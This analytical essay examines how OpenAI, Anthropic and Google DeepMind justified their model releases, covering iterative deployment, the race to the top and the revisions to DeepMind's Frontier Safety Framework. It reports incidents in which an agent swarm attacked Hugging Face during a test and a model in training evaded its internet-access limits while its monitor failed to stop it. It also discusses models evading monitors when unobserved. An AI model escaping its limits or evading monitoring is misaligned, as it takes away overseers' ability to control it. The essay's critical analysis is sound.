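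When interviewer Ben Thompson called Brockman a vocal proponent of getting things out into the world and reacting to what happens, Brockman did not object. Later in the interview, he said that OpenAI treated safety, security, alignment and capability "all as requirements", and that the first three were becoming almost the bottleneck to development. He presented this as something OpenAI had always believed. Altman's 2023 essay contains a similar idea, but he wrote only that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress should increase. A requirement is stricter, because a company that fails to meet one is supposed to stop.

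Leike resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint about the company's priorities. He may still have agreed with the argument he had signed in 2022, because someone can believe that a lab learns from releasing models and also think it puts too little effort into using what it learns.

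### A worked example

Whether repairs keep up with the danger depends on how quickly the company removes flaws and how quickly the damage from each remaining flaw grows. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

Suppose a company's first model has 64 flaws, and each does one unit of damage. The company fixes half of the remaining flaws before each new release. The expected loss from a release is the number of flaws left times the damage each does.

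| Release | Flaws left | Expected loss if damage per flaw doubles | Expected loss if damage per flaw triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 64 | 64 × 1 = 64 | 64 × 1 = 64 |
| Second | 32 | 32 × 2 = 64 | 32 × 3 = 96 |
| Third | 16 | 16 × 4 = 64 | 16 × 9 = 144 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 8 × 27 = 216 |
| Fifth | 4 | 4 × 16 = 64 | 4 × 81 = 324 |
| Sixth | 2 | 2 × 32 = 64 | 2 × 243 = 486 |

If the damage per flaw doubles with each release, the repairs cancel the growth and the expected loss stays level. If the damage per flaw triples, the expected loss grows 1.5 times per release and reaches about 7.6 times its starting value after five more releases. By then the company has repaired 62 of its 64 flaws. It could truthfully say that every model had fewer flaws than the one before, even though its releases had become more dangerous.

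If the company repairs a share *r* of the remaining flaws at each release and the damage per flaw grows by a factor *g*, the expected loss is multiplied by *g* × (1 − *r*) each time. The loss falls only if that number is below 1. If the damage per flaw triples with each release, the company has to repair more than two thirds of the remaining flaws each time to reduce the expected loss.

The example favors the company by assuming that new models bring no new flaws, but it leaves out the benefits of releasing them. Besides repairing flaws, a company can slow the growth in damage by limiting who may use a dangerous ability, as OpenAI did with Astra in 2026.

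### A failure that nobody can undo

In this example, each flaw that users run into does some harm, but the company survives and staff fix the flaw before the next release. Now suppose that one of the 64 flaws would lead to people permanently losing control of an AI system. If staff find it in testing, they don't need deployment to discover it. If they miss it, the first serious failure may leave them no chance to fix it in a later release, even if they have repaired the other 63 flaws.

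Small chances of such a failure also add up. If every release had an independent 1% chance of failing this way, the chance of at least one failure after *n* releases would be 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is about 5% after five releases, 11% after 12 and 39% after 50. Splitting one large step into ten small ones therefore lowers the overall risk only if each small step carries less than about a tenth of the large step's risk.

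OpenAI's best reply is that a fatal flaw would probably appear first in a milder form. If a weak model deceived people in small ways, researchers could learn that a stronger one might do so in large ways. This argument explains why OpenAI relies so heavily on the idea of continuous progress. But thezvi thinks that safety methods may well stop working at the same time as failures become much more dangerous, because greater ability would cause both. For example, if monitors catch a model too weak to evade them, that is little evidence that they would catch one capable of evading them. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

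The argument that mistakes can be repaired therefore fails for any model that could cause an irreversible failure. A lab needs some way to decide against the next step before such a failure happens, although this does not show that a single large step would be safer than several small ones.

### Robinson's case against trial and error

On 3 October 2026, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. The framework was supposed to define when OpenAI should stop.

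Robinson agreed that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", which is how he described iterative deployment. But he argued that the approach "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), and that these failures grow in scale as systems become more capable. His argument resembles the right-hand column of the table, though he based it on incidents and it did not depend on any particular rate of growth.

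In one incident, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, during a security test. In a later incident, a model in training got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and staff ended the run two and a half hours later, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese account of the essay.

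Neither failure began with a release to the public. OpenAI's case for iterative deployment assumes that the lab is safe but teaches staff too little, and that surprises happen in public use. In July, however, a lab test harmed an outside company. Strictly speaking, these incidents are therefore evidence against building something first and strengthening the safeguards after it goes wrong, which was Robinson's wider target, rather than against releasing models in steps. A lab cannot avoid that problem by delaying a launch.

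Robinson also made the argument about irreversible failure, writing that the harm from permanently losing control of AI "would be much greater than the harm from any single meltdown", according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. Most reports quoted his line that the time for trial and error is over as an unconditional statement. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes a fuller version that begins "If this is the situation".

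Robinson probably meant the situation described by Paul Christiano, whose ideas had influenced Anthropic's first safety policy and who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026. Wallstreetcn reports that Robinson quoted Christiano's warning of a real risk that AI's rapid progress would very soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Someone who thinks this risk is remote could accept Robinson's reasoning and still favour trial and error for now.

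Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reports that he wanted AI companies to rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that he wanted new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is watching before anyone builds significantly more capable systems. In a passage reproduced in Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, he called for "something much closer to perfection the first time" and said that labs should run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning.

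OpenAI had said in 2025 that it already drew on the layered defences used in aerospace and nuclear power. But according to Wallstreetcn, Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. Both statements may be true, since a company can borrow an idea from another industry without hiring people who know how to apply it.

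The comparison with those industries has a weakness, which Tom's Hardware partly acknowledged when it noted that they learned about safety through disasters that killed thousands of people. Aircraft engineers know how aircraft fail largely because aircraft have crashed. No similar record exists for AI systems that might behave differently when unobserved, and nobody can safely collect one if the worst failure is irreversible. Outside experts could help OpenAI with alarms that don't shut anything down. Robinson's case on the larger danger depends on the new science, which may take much longer to develop than it takes to hire a nuclear engineer.

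Robinson also argued that current tests cannot guarantee how a model will behave after deployment. OpenAI's staff had said nearly the same thing since 2022, as a reason to release models and learn from their use. That reasoning works when the tests miss something like spam for dubious medical products, because the company can find and ban the spammers. But if the tests could miss a danger that leads to a permanent loss of control, their limits are a reason to delay release.

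### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. He added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was improving security in its research and testing environments, training models to act responsibly, working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Gulf News' *AI safety debate intensifies as former OpenAI staff calls for stricter oversight*.

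OpenAI did pause some training in 2026, so the reply rebuts any suggestion that the company never stops. But it doesn't answer Robinson's main charge, because OpenAI paused after things had gone wrong. Better monitoring and stronger test environments are useful repairs, but they also came after a failure.

Brockman had faced a similar charge a month before the essay appeared. Thompson told him that the Hugging Face incident made OpenAI look unconcerned about security, because it had announced a programme for defenders in February without checking whether its own sandbox, the sealed test environment, was secure. Brockman answered that the test did have a sandbox, and that some of OpenAI's best engineers had started building a more secure one early in the year. OpenAI had since assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems, and had used Astra to look for weaknesses.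 He conceded that OpenAI might have done this a couple of months earlier, but said it would have made much less progress with much less capable models.

His answer is a reasonable account of how to use engineers' time but a weaker defence of trial and error, because a company that waits for a more capable model to secure its systems has to build and test that model before the systems are secure.

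The reply also leaves open who will decide when to stop. Gulf News, citing the Israeli outlet CTech, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026. The team had assessed the risks of the company's models and developed safeguards. OpenAI said other teams had taken over the work. They may do it just as well, but outsiders would find it harder to tell which staff could now hold back a launch.

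## How did Anthropic staff argue for a race to the top?

Anthropic's leaders accept part of OpenAI's case for releasing models. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei said that nobody truly knows what models can do "until they're deployed to a million people". But Anthropic's founders also appeal to a race to the top, which OpenAI's argument doesn't depend on.

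Anthropic staff expect a race to the top to work in steps. A careful lab succeeds commercially. Recruits, customers and journalists reward it for some safety practice, so rivals adopt the practice too. Once several companies follow the practice, regulators can require it of everyone.

### What the phrase has meant

Anthropic staff argued for a race to the top before the idea had that name. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Dario Amodei said the company should set a good example and encourage other labs to do the same. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said the company published its safety research partly so that other organisations could adapt it. Both stressed how little one company could do alone, and hoped that labs, universities and governments would work together.

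In the summer of 2023, Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that it was possible to get companies "to compete to do the best safety research" and use it in recruiting. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked what Anthropic would do once a single training run cost $10 billion, Amodei described three possibilities. The company could fall behind the most capable models of the day, but he doubted that its research would then be worth much. It could keep up and accept the trade-offs, which he thought were better than they looked because of the race to the top. Or labs and governments might decide to build more slowly, which he hoped would happen and said Anthropic would support.

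In his November 2026 essay, Amodei described three ways one lab can influence others. Other labs can adopt safety techniques it publishes, match the responsible practices that attract talented people to it, and face better public oversight because it has shared detailed analyses of the risks. He has denied that "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He doesn't seem to have redefined the term to escape criticism, since he was already talking about competition over safety research in the 2023 interview.

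He changed his view of how far ahead Anthropic should be. In 2022 he wanted models "reasonably close to state of the art" because the company needed them for its research. In 2026 he wrote that the race to the top works better for the leading company, since it can do more to pull the others upward.

In the same essay, Amodei opposed a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So he also believes in a race to build AI before authoritarian states do, though he doesn't call it the race to the top.

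### Why a careful lab needs to sell its models

In its March 2023 *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic argued that a safety lab needs frontier models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers have to see how each method changes as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models. Researchers who want to look inside a model or retrain it have to build their own, because access through another company's API isn't enough.

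Models like these are expensive, so the lab needs customers or investors. This explains why Anthropic sells a product, but not why OpenAI or Google would follow its example. In his reading notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, Matuschak asked whether other labs would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic published, and why. He also complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who would all have strong reasons to go faster.

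Commercial success could pay for the research and give Anthropic some standing in the industry even if customers don't care about safety. A stronger version of the argument is that caution itself attracts business, but most of Amodei's own examples suggest that it loses business. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT came out, because it was unsure of the model's safety and didn't want to "kick off a race". He said the delay had "real commercial consequences".

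Anthropic's delay in releasing Claude is good evidence that the company was willing to lose money for its principles, but a rival could reasonably take it as a warning against holding back. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the meantime, and the race between AI companies began despite the delay.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Daniela Amodei explained to the Future of Life Institute that this protects the company if shareholders object when it holds back a profitable model to do more safety research. The law permits this caution but doesn't require it, and an investor who dislikes it can still refuse to invest in the next funding round.

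### What recruits and customers reward

The main evidence for the next step is Amodei's own account of hiring, in which recruits tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that those companies take an interest "almost without fail", but he doesn't name any company or practice, so outsiders can't check whether a rival changed anything or only asked questions. Anthropic also asked the recruits to pass on this message, so the rivals were hearing it at a competitor's request.

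Zvi, who blogs as thezvi, likes this dynamic but sees a flaw in it. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which gives the other company a false idea of how much the practice matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good. A rival might well adopt a practice because of a false impression, but it would have little reason to keep the practice once it found that it could hire without it.

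Amodei had been more specific in 2023, when he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Anthropic had competed for recruits with its interpretability research, which means looking inside a model to work out why it behaves as it does. He said other labs eventually began working on interpretability too, whether or not they had cared about it before.

He also admitted that this works badly for cybersecurity, because a company has to keep many of its defences secret and so can't advertise them. He hoped instead that recruits would learn to avoid labs that suffered leaks. That would punish a lab after a failure, when someone may already have stolen its models. The gap matters because protecting model weights from theft is half of what Anthropic's own safety levels require. A race for recruits favours the practices that outsiders can see, which may not be the ones that reduce risk most.

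Amodei wrote only that a similar dynamic "sometimes" exists with customers and the media. The argument therefore relies mostly on the job market, where it could also backfire. When people who care about safety gather at one company, the others have fewer employees pressing for caution from inside. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they didn't feel its leadership was taking the risks seriously. Their departure gave OpenAI a more careful competitor, but it also deprived OpenAI of some of its more careful staff, a loss that the argument about hiring leaves out.

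### What rivals copied

Rivals did take up several practices that Anthropic promoted, though competition isn't the only possible reason.

| Practice | Order | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Future Anthropic founders at Google Brain and OpenAI, then Anthropic, then more work at other labs | Scientific interest; researchers moving between labs |
| Safety framework | Anthropic (September 2023), OpenAI (December 2023), Google DeepMind (May 2024) | A shared outside source; requests from governments |
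| Restricted early access | Anthropic, then OpenAI and Google (2026) | More dangerous models |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Anthropic, then OpenAI (2026) | Public alarm after security incidents |

Amodei relies most on the safety frameworks. He told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that after Anthropic released the first one, the other companies "all followed suit". The order of release fits his account, but the other labs could have learned directly from ARC Evals, as Anthropic had.

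Governments were also asking for such documents. Britain asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic published its framework about six weeks before the summit, and OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework only days before. Google DeepMind published its framework in the week before the Seoul summit of May 2024, where 16 companies promised to produce one.

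Competition for recruits doesn't explain why the frameworks appeared so close to summits. Government pressure therefore explains the timing at least as well as Anthropic's example does, and probably better for Google DeepMind. Both may have mattered, since a government can more easily ask every company for a safety policy when one company has already written one. The timing can't show that the others would have done nothing if Anthropic hadn't gone first.

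The interpretability example is weaker because the founders had worked on interpretability before they started Anthropic. They told the Future of Life Institute that co-founder Chris Olah had worked at Google Brain on DeepDream, an early method for visualizing what an image model has learned, and that members of the group had studied the neurons of models at OpenAI. Rivals may have expanded their interpretability teams because this research was attracting recruits to Anthropic, but they already knew about the field.

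Restricted access could also have spread by example, although OpenAI had its own reason to limit access to GPT-6 Astra, having placed the model at the highest danger level in its framework.

Embedded evaluators are outside examiners who work inside a lab with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to admit them in September 2026 as part of Amodei's plan for pacing, and OpenAI then made the same promise. This is the clearest case of one lab matching another, but Zvi reports that neither has provided the full access it described, partly because labs have intellectual property to protect. A rival can quickly match a promise like this, but keeping it requires spending money and giving up some secrecy, and Anthropic had not set much of an example of doing so.

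Speaking about other labs, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations, "Sometimes they do something great and we follow them." That is what one would expect if labs compete on safety, but it also suggests that the competition may not depend on Anthropic in particular.

### From common practice to law

Before Anthropic had a theory of how to get rules for AI, Daniela Amodei described the need for them. She had worked at Stripe, a payments company, where she was constantly aware of the checks that financial regulation placed on the business. She told the Future of Life Institute she was amazed that AI was still largely unregulated. Labs that wanted to avoid worsening a race had no clear guidelines, so each was working out its own. She hoped industry bodies would soon define what a safe model looks like.

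By November 2026 Dario Amodei wanted legislation. He proposed five principles, and three of them (on risk assessment, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators) cover things that Anthropic was already doing to some extent. Advocates of the race to the top see this as its last step. After a company shows that a practice is workable, lawmakers impose it on companies that would never have copied it. Amodei doesn't think the earlier steps are enough, and wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

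But a practice can lose much of its value when it becomes law. Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and kept its own Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. He infers that a lab will, if necessary, write one document to satisfy the law and another for actual use. He also doubts that a legal requirement could stop a reluctant company such as xAI or Meta from producing a risk report with little in it. Anthropic's reports are useful largely because the people who write them want to find problems, and that motivation is hard to require by law.

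### Staying near the frontier without advancing it

In Anthropic's early years, its staff made the separate claim that the company would work near the frontier without pushing it forward. In the March 2022 Future of Life Institute interview, Dario Amodei said Anthropic "shouldn't be racing ahead", shouldn't build models much bigger than other labs' and shouldn't try to increase the hype about them.

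A year later, Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research, and begun offering it to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic said the company wanted to avoid "making things worse" by advancing capabilities or race dynamics.

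None of these statements is a promise never to release the best model available, but some people believed they had heard such a promise in private. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, had the impression from Amodei that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". The writer Gwern Branwen recalled that a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 left him believing Anthropic would build frontier models for research but release only second-best ones, and would wait for another lab to go first.

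*Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum discussion from April 2024, includes the claim that senior staff had given AI safety people the same impression, and the remark that "nobody has quotes".

Anthropic released Claude 3 on 4 March 2024. Willison wrote that day, in *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, that no other model had consistently beaten GPT-4 in the year since its release, but that Opus, the largest version of Claude 3, now did so on the scores Anthropic reported. Anthropic hypothesized in its announcement that being at the frontier of AI development was "the most effective way to steer its trajectory towards positive societal outcomes". This view is much closer to Amodei's position in 2026 than in 2022.

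How far Claude 3 advanced the frontier is less clear. Anthropic had mostly compared it with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, and acknowledged in a footnote that engineers had reported higher scores for the newer GPT-4 Turbo. A forum reader who collected the published results found that Turbo scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on every test with published results for both. Anthropic could fairly say that it had not moved the frontier much, but only by playing down its own advertising.

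Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, answered critics in the forum discussion of the launch. He wrote that he had tried to understand the company's strategy before joining and had never concluded that it would avoid advancing the state of the art. He remembered a vaguer plan to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety work. He said the Responsible Scaling Policy had since made the strategy more definite, because Anthropic would now build and release models only within the policy's limits. Another forum member later reported that, according to several employees, staying behind had once been a priority in practice but never an explicit commitment.

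Hubinger can speak reliably about his own understanding, but not about what Amodei told an investor. His appeal to the scaling policy is also incomplete, because the policy tests whether a model is too dangerous to release with the available safeguards, but not whether releasing it will make competitors hurry. Even a harmless model could have that effect. One critic replied that he had read the policy as adding safety conditions to a general intention to stay at or behind the frontier, and that nothing in it indicated the intention had been dropped.

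The evidence that Anthropic broke a public promise is weak, because its public wording was never firm. The evidence that Amodei reassured people in private is better, because Moskovitz and Branwen give similar accounts, though neither account comes with a written record. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* allows that Anthropic might reasonably not consider itself bound, but calls it disappointing that the company hadn't clarified its commitments after the confusion over Claude 3. That seems fair, since Anthropic gained from its reputation for restraint, perhaps most of all among recruits, and could easily have corrected it.

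### Does a leading lab speed up everyone?

The main objection to the race to the top is that a careful lab at the frontier makes AI arrive sooner. When one company releases a better model, its rivals risk losing customers and investors, so they spend more and release earlier. A reader replying to *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* accepted that research money had to come from somewhere, but thought the result looked like "an accelerated race". The reader guessed that Anthropic staff felt the race was out of their control, and argued that slowing it should be one of the company's top priorities.

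The size of the effect depends on how far ahead the new model is. *Was Releasing Claude-3 Net-Negative*, another forum post, considered whether the launch would lead OpenAI to move people and computing power into capabilities research. It concluded that OpenAI was under little pressure to do anything drastic, because Claude 3 was not far ahead. A model as good as the one OpenAI planned to have by January 2025 might have changed OpenAI's plans much more.

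In 2023 Anthropic acknowledged a "difficult trade-off" between speeding up dangerous technology and falling too far behind to do useful research. Amodei now writes of "a real tension", because leading gives a company more influence but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, but less powerfully.

Zvi draws on that footnote to object that Anthropic's example leads other labs to race toward superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as well as toward better safety practices. He considers Anthropic's own practices still woefully inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the race toward superintelligence, especially when a company could promote the same practices from second or joint first place.

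An example with invented numbers illustrates why the footnote matters. Suppose the chance of a disaster would be 10% without Anthropic, and each additional year of safety work before dangerous models arrive reduces it by a tenth. If Anthropic leads, dangerous models arrive a year early, which raises the risk to about 11.1%, but its practices spread and cut that by 12%, to about 9.8%, slightly lower than if the company didn't exist. Now suppose that from second place Anthropic would speed up nobody and its practices would cut the original 10% risk by 9%, to 9.1%. In that case, the risk would be lower if Anthropic followed than if it led.

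Amodei claims that a company run like Anthropic could reduce overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Even if he is right, that doesn't mean the company should lead.

His best reply is that many companies can build powerful AI, so one lab's effect on the pace is small. He told the Future of Life Institute in 2022 that everyone seemed to have a large language model, and Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude that year did not prevent the rush after ChatGPT. This reply is convincing for a lab in the middle of the field, but less so for one that has pulled ahead, because its rivals then have something new to catch up with.

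Amodei also argues that "our track record validates the overall strategy", and writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi agrees that the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it doesn't. These sacrifices are evidence that Anthropic means what it says, but not that its presence has slowed the race or made other labs safer on balance.

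In 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic and OpenAI were "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. But if rivals copy Anthropic, as he says they do, then Anthropic has already influenced OpenAI's behaviour, and comparing the two companies will not show by how much. The comparison also can't show how much the race has sped up AI development, since both companies are in it.

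How much the lost time matters depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. In *Core views*, Anthropic described optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, and said it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic one until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Losing a year does little harm if safety turns out to be easy. If it is close to impossible, spreading today's best practices will help very little, and the lost year might have been the most valuable resource available.

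When Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 how likely each scenario was, Amodei declined to give numbers and said all of them deserved serious consideration. In 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed AI could be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi could find no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or how he would discover he was wrong in time to stop.

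## How did Google DeepMind staff justify their releases?

Google DeepMind has published detailed rules for testing models before release, but it has no named doctrine comparable to iterative deployment or the race to the top. OpenAI staff argued that releasing models makes later ones safer, and Anthropic staff argued that selling them gives a careful lab influence over its rivals. Google DeepMind's official case is more modest: it says that AI brings large benefits and that the company may release a model once it judges the risk acceptable.

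Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), writing for the company in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, hoped AI would help with climate change, drug discovery and economic productivity. They warned that strong safeguards may slow innovation and reduce access to models' capabilities, so the company would weigh benefits against risks.

This position avoids some of the disputed questions in the other two, such as whether rivals copy a careful lab. But it depends heavily on the tests and on whoever decides what counts as acceptable.

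### How a model qualifies for release

The tests look for "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm. The levels in the first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, included a model's ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat and its ability to rent computers and run extra copies of itself on them.

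Google DeepMind planned to test its models each time their "effective compute" (a combined measure of model size, training data, algorithms and computing power) grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. It would set the warning threshold low enough that a model would cross it at least one such interval before reaching the dangerous level.

If a model does not reach a critical level, the company treats the model's severe risks as acceptable. If it does reach one, staff add safeguards and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is low enough. An internal body must accept the safety case before a general release.

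To find out whether the safeguards work, testers try to misuse the model. If they can't do harm with it, an outsider probably can't either. Because an outsider may try much harder, the company gives its testers advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. It also sees value in using testers who did not build the safeguards, from a separate internal team or from outside the company, because they are less likely to share the builders' blind spots.

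The weakest part of this reasoning is the comparison with competitors. In the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind wrote that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every lab reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them, which is the opposite of what Anthropic hopes for.

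In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), Google DeepMind said it might relax its recommended security if a model was no more capable than widely available models that "have not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". In the third version, the other models only needed to have weaker security.

### Four versions of the framework

| Version | If adequate safeguards aren't ready | Who approves a release |
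|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The company "would" put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests | Not stated |
| 2.0, February 2025 | Its plan "may involve" a hold | Corporate bodies, with three councils named as examples |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No mention of a hold; conditions for accepting the risk | "The appropriate governance function" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No mention of a hold; more detailed conditions | "The appropriate governance function" |

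Google DeepMind's 2024 framework allowed the company an alternative to pausing, so it never made a pause commitment as firm as Anthropic's. By September 2025 the company had removed the sentence about pausing. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) called the new version the company's most comprehensive yet and did not mention the removal.

A model that reaches a critical level needs internal approval before Google DeepMind can release it to the public. The condition for developing such a model further is looser. The company must have adequate security first, but it can count its security as adequate if it matches what other labs apply to similar models.

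Other changes made the framework stricter. Version 3.0 extended safety cases to large internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. Version 3.1 added lower warning levels for significant but not severe harm, and raised the recommended security against theft by insiders and well-funded criminals.

A GovAI team member, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed these additions but found the governance section thin. The company doesn't explain who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. It was more specific in version 2.0, where it named an AGI Safety Council among the bodies that would approve its plans.

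Google DeepMind gave one reason for limiting what it would do alone. Since version 2.0 it has written that its recommended security levels will have little social value unless the whole field applies them. If thieves can take an equally capable model from a less secure lab, Google DeepMind's own security protects the public much less. But this is a better argument for common rules than for a low standard at one company, since a lab that waits for everyone else gives the others a reason to wait too.

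### The argument from gradual progress

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the technical thinking behind the framework. They assumed that AI capabilities won't jump suddenly as long as developers increase computing power and research effort gradually. On that assumption, a lab can test its safety methods on each generation of models and prepare for the next few, without needing methods that work on an AI of any strength.

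OpenAI started from nearly the same premise and concluded that deployment helps safety, but Shah and his colleagues used theirs to justify repeated testing, which a lab can do without releasing anything. They rejected trial and error for the worst harms, writing that "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild" before deciding what to do. They did recommend staged deployment, but to guard against a model's mistakes, which they considered less likely to cause severe harm than misuse or a model knowingly acting against its developer's intent.

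Their premise concerns inputs such as compute, not calendar time. Google DeepMind staff thought it plausible that AI systems would begin to automate AI research, which would make progress much faster. In a hypothetical case, a sixfold increase in effective compute takes eight months today and would take one month with automated researchers. The lab would still run a test at every sixfold increase, but it would have one month to act on the result instead of eight. The staff suggested giving AI systems more of the safety work in that case, which helps only if people can trust those systems.

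They also feared that competition could cause "a potential race to the bottom on safety" and called for agreement on common standards. But they excluded harms that arise from incentives between companies from the paper's scope, so they didn't address critics' objection to Anthropic that a leading lab's releases make everyone else hurry.

### Who was speaking for the company?

Most of these texts give the company's official framing. Shah was one of eight people who developed the first framework, and its leadership included Allan Dafoe, Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive. Legg and Dafoe also co-wrote the 2025 paper, as did Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models. Legg also signed *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a shorter company post published with the paper.

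Nanda signed a 30-author paper, which is evidence that he accepted its general approach, but not that he would defend any particular release. Hassabis, Legg, Dafoe and Shah helped to make the policy, so their agreement with the framework is even weaker evidence of the company's influence on them.

In December 2025, Shah told Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he opposed the public pressure on AI companies to make firm safety commitments, because research keeps changing which actions are best. Two or three years earlier, he said, many people wanted to train models on more writing about AI alignment so the models could help with alignment research. Researchers now tend to favour removing such text, because a model might learn from it how to play a malicious AI or how to evade its developer's safeguards. A lab that had promised to add the text would have had to keep doing something harmful.

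Shah's example is a good argument against promising to use a particular method, but a much weaker one against committing to pause, because a lab that commits to pause can still change its safeguards. He gave the interview about ten weeks after Google DeepMind dropped its sentence about a hold, but he was talking about commitments in general and didn't present his view as an explanation of that change.

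He was one of the framework's original developers, and he said publicly that AI safety advocates put too much weight on evaluating a model just before release. He argued that a lab can roughly predict how capable its next model will be from the computing power and labour it spends, so a last-minute capability test is less likely to surprise anyone. This fits the first framework, under which tests followed growth in effective compute. In version 3.0, however, the company had just given pre-release tests more prominence by promising a risk assessment for the first external deployment of each new frontier model.

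Shah made an exception for a model's inclination to misbehave, which small changes in training can alter a lot. He said that before any launch, Google DeepMind checks whether the model will help write a suicide note or incite violence, and that "if the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model".

### Safety work inside a competitive lab

Hassabis warned the industry in early 2023 against moving fast and breaking things, and has since spoken about the commercial race that followed ChatGPT. In September 2026 he expressed support for Amodei's pacing proposal, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. A chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down can still compete if it doesn't, but his company's safety staff then have to work at its competitors' pace.

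Shah said that Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, following instructions and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly make the model worse at several of the others, so the company can make only a few safety improvements at a time, he said. He advised outsiders to treat AI labs as "apathetic" rather than hostile. The labs do care, he said, but somebody has to show them exactly what to do and why it won't harm anything else.

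He cited his own team as evidence that Google DeepMind cares about AGI safety, since the company didn't have to spend money on it. He also thought that safety teams inside companies probably have the most influence on the technical safety of AI systems. This is a serious reason for a worried researcher to join a lab, though it comes from the head of such a team.

His account also gives a reason to worry about frequent launches. If safety changes take a long time to build into a model, staff can make fewer of them when the gap between models is shorter. Shah partly answered this concern by saying that staff can update the filters around a model after release without retraining it. Filters can stop many harmful requests, but he acknowledged that they can't solve every problem.

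He was also less worried than many of his colleagues in the field. He thought it plausible that AI systems would develop goals catastrophically different from humanity's, but found no argument that convinced him to expect it by default. Someone who does expect it could accept everything he said about how hard it is to change Gemini and still conclude that the company should release less often.

### The late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

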